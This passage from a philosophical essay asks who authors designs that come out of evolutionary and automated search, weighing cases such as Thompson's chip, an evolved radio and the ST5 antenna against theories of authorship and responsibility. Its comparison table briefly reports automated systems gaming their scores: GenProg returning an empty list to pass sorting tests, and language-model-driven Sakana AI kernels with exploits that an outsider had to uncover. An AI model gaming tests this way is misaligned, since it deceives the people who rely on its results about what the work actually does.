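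This difference doesn't show that the team worked out the bends. One might say that the bends belong to the team because nobody else has a claim to them, but it is equally possible that nobody worked them out.

People also use methods they don't understand. Brey describes the economic historian Joel Mokyr's distinction between techniques and the knowledge that made them possible. A person can master a technique without that knowledge, which may exist only in other people's minds or may have been lost. But such a person usually knows which steps to follow, whereas Thompson had no recipe for a tone discriminator until the evolutionary run was over.

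The reply works against anyone who requires an author to have complete foresight or understanding, because Silver, the artist and the baker all lack one or the other, and each is still the author of something. It doesn't show that they authored the parts they discovered, delegated or failed to understand, just as the architect designed the building but not the steelwork.

### Dividing the design into levels

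We can accept both the doubts and the reply if we say that a person can be the author of a design at one level but not at another. On this view, an engineer who writes a scoring rule is the author of the task, and of the behaviour to the extent that her rule specified it. She is not the author of the mechanism unless she restricted the search so much that it had little left to find.

Hilpinen's scribe is a precedent for this view, since he is the author of a copy but not of its words. The view also fits Lohn's account of the antenna, and it explains why the broad claims in Koza's patent are easier to credit to people than the evolved constants are.

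On the level view, Thompson is not the author of the mechanism, where "mechanism" should mean the arrangement of the parts and not the physics of silicon. Otherwise the view is open to the objection that nobody is the author of a whole mechanism. A carpenter may have no idea what holds wood fibres together, but we don't say that she is the author only of the chair's task and behaviour. She took the wood as she found it and decided how to put the pieces together. Thompson also took his material as he found it, but he did not decide how to connect the 32 cells.

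Another objection is that an engineer's decisions often affect the arrangement directly. Thompson ruled out a clock, Lohn's team fixed the number of arms, and Koza's team almost certainly supplied a controller to build on. A single verdict on the whole mechanism is too crude for such designs, so it is better to consider each feature separately. For example, Lohn's team decided that the antenna would be one unbranched wire fed from below, but did not choose the angle of each bend.

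The team did influence the angles, since their revisions for the new orbit led to a different shape. In Hilpinen's terms, the bends depended on the team's intention to make an antenna for that orbit. But the team could not have predicted how changing the score would change a particular bend. Someone who throws paint at a wall from further away also gets a different outline without designing it. A shape is therefore less closely connected to a person when it only depends on their intentions than when they have worked it out.

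### The evolved radio as a test

The evolved radio is a difficult case for the level view because even its behaviour was unwanted. Layzell set the task of producing a steady signal, but the circuit only amplified one from nearby computers. Setting a task that the circuit did not perform would be a strange reason to call him the radio's author.

He did specify some of its behaviour, since the output met his formula's standard throughout the test. But writing the score gives a person a much weaker claim to anything outside the test, such as the fluctuations he and Bird saw later.

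The level view therefore needs something like Hilpinen's success condition: setting a task makes a person the author of a design, at the level of the task, only if the design performs the task. With this addition, Layzell is not the author of the radio at that level. He caused it and decided a few of its features, such as the limit of ten transistors, but he had no part in choosing the aerial or the source of the signal.

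Hilpinen's verdict would depend on how general a description can be. The radio wasn't the oscillator Layzell wanted, but it was an electronic circuit, which he also wanted. If "circuit" is enough, he was the author of every candidate in the run, including those that did nothing, and the condition rules out almost nothing. If the description has to be of what he ran the experiment to get, the radio was a by-product, like the tailor's scraps. The second reading is more useful, though Hilpinen's wording requires only some description of the right type.

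The answer is clearer on Thomasson's theory. Layzell's intention to make an oscillator was not largely successful in this case, and he did not intend to make a radio. But suppose he loaded the same bits the next day, with the same computers running nearby, to show a visitor how a circuit can pick up radio waves. He would then have a definite idea of what he was making, and he would succeed. On this theory, the configured board would be a radio he had made, even though every switch was set as it had been the day before.

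That seems right, and it shows that her theory leaves out where the design came from. On the second day, Layzell would be like the scribe, deliberately making one particular radio by copying an arrangement he had not worked out. Intending to make an object can make a person its maker, but it can't make that person the source of a design that already existed.

Hilpinen discusses a similar case from art, in which an artist puts an unaltered piece of driftwood in a gallery. On one view, choosing and presenting the driftwood makes the artist its author as a work of art, even though the artist did not shape the wood. Bird and Layzell likewise presented the radio as evidence about how sensors arise, and they authored that use of it.

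If the radio had disturbed important equipment, Johnson could reasonably have counted Layzell among those responsible, because he had built the board and started the run. Dennett would instead look at what the circuit does well, and by that standard it was a bad oscillator and a crude receiver.

### The seven cases side by side

The table gives one or two representative results where a case contains several.

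| Case | What people fixed | What they expected | What they understood | What they adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's tone discriminator | Part of the chip, the two tones, the score | An unconventional use of silicon | How the circuit settles on an output, but not what keeps time | The circuit, as a research result |
| Evolved radio | The board, ten transistors, a two-millisecond test | An oscillator | Where the signal came from and roughly how it got in | The radio, as evidence about sensors |
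| Sims's towers and GenProg's empty list | Simulated physics and a speed score; tests of order | Walking creatures; a repaired sorting program | Why each result scored well | Neither |
| ST5 antenna | The type of antenna, the construction commands, the score | An antenna that met the requirements | Its radiation pattern, but not a reason for each bend | The antenna, for a space mission |
| Dawkins's insects and Stanley's car | The drawing program and the size or type of mutations | Trees; alien faces | What the pictures looked like, but not how to get them at will | Both, as pictures |
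| Koza's controllers | Building blocks and the score | Better controllers | Enough to test them and claim a shared feature | The controllers, as the team's inventions |
| AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule and Sakana AI's kernels | The evaluator or test, the language models | More efficient code | The rule, which engineers could read; the kernels' exploits only after an outsider looked | The rule; the faulty kernels only until the correction |

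Nobody expected the particular design that came out in any of the seven cases. If authorship required detailed foresight, none of the designs would have an author. If a general aim is enough, the ST5 engineers and Koza's team easily qualify as authors, but Sims and the testers at Lincoln Laboratory do not, because their results defeated the aim.

Whether people adopted a result depended little on whether they understood it. Sims knew exactly why his towers scored well, but he got rid of them. Stanley published a picture of a car without needing to know how its network drew the wheels. People adopted a result when it did something they wanted, and most of them could judge that without understanding how it worked.

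Although their conclusions differ, the theories all give the person who starts the run some part in what it produces. Even Matthias, who most wants to excuse the programmer, calls the programmer a creator. Hilpinen, Thomasson and Johnson all allow for properties or outputs that the maker did not specify, and Bringsjord and his colleagues ask only for an explanation afterwards. Matthias comes closest to requiring foresight, since he thinks it unjust to hold people responsible for behaviour they could not predict.

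Some of the apparent conflicts arise because these philosophers are answering different questions. Hilpinen and Thomasson ask what makes something an artifact of a certain kind. Johnson and Matthias ask who should answer for harm, and Bringsjord and his colleagues ask whether a machine has a mind. Someone could accept Johnson's view of the learning worm and still deny that its designer had invented the methods it learned.

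Two disagreements remain. Johnson and Matthias disagree about a designer who did not know what a system would do, and Thomasson and Dennett disagree about how far a maker's intention determines what a thing is. Thomasson holds that something is a clock only if somebody meant to make a clock and largely succeeded. Dennett would count an object that nobody meant as a clock as one if it keeps good time and people use it to tell the time.

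Neither dispute settles who, if anyone, authored the bends in the ST5 antenna. Hilpinen's view that authorship comes in degrees is the closest to an answer, because it allows that the team authored the antenna but had only a small share in authoring its exact shape. He doesn't say how to measure that share, or whether somebody else must hold the rest.
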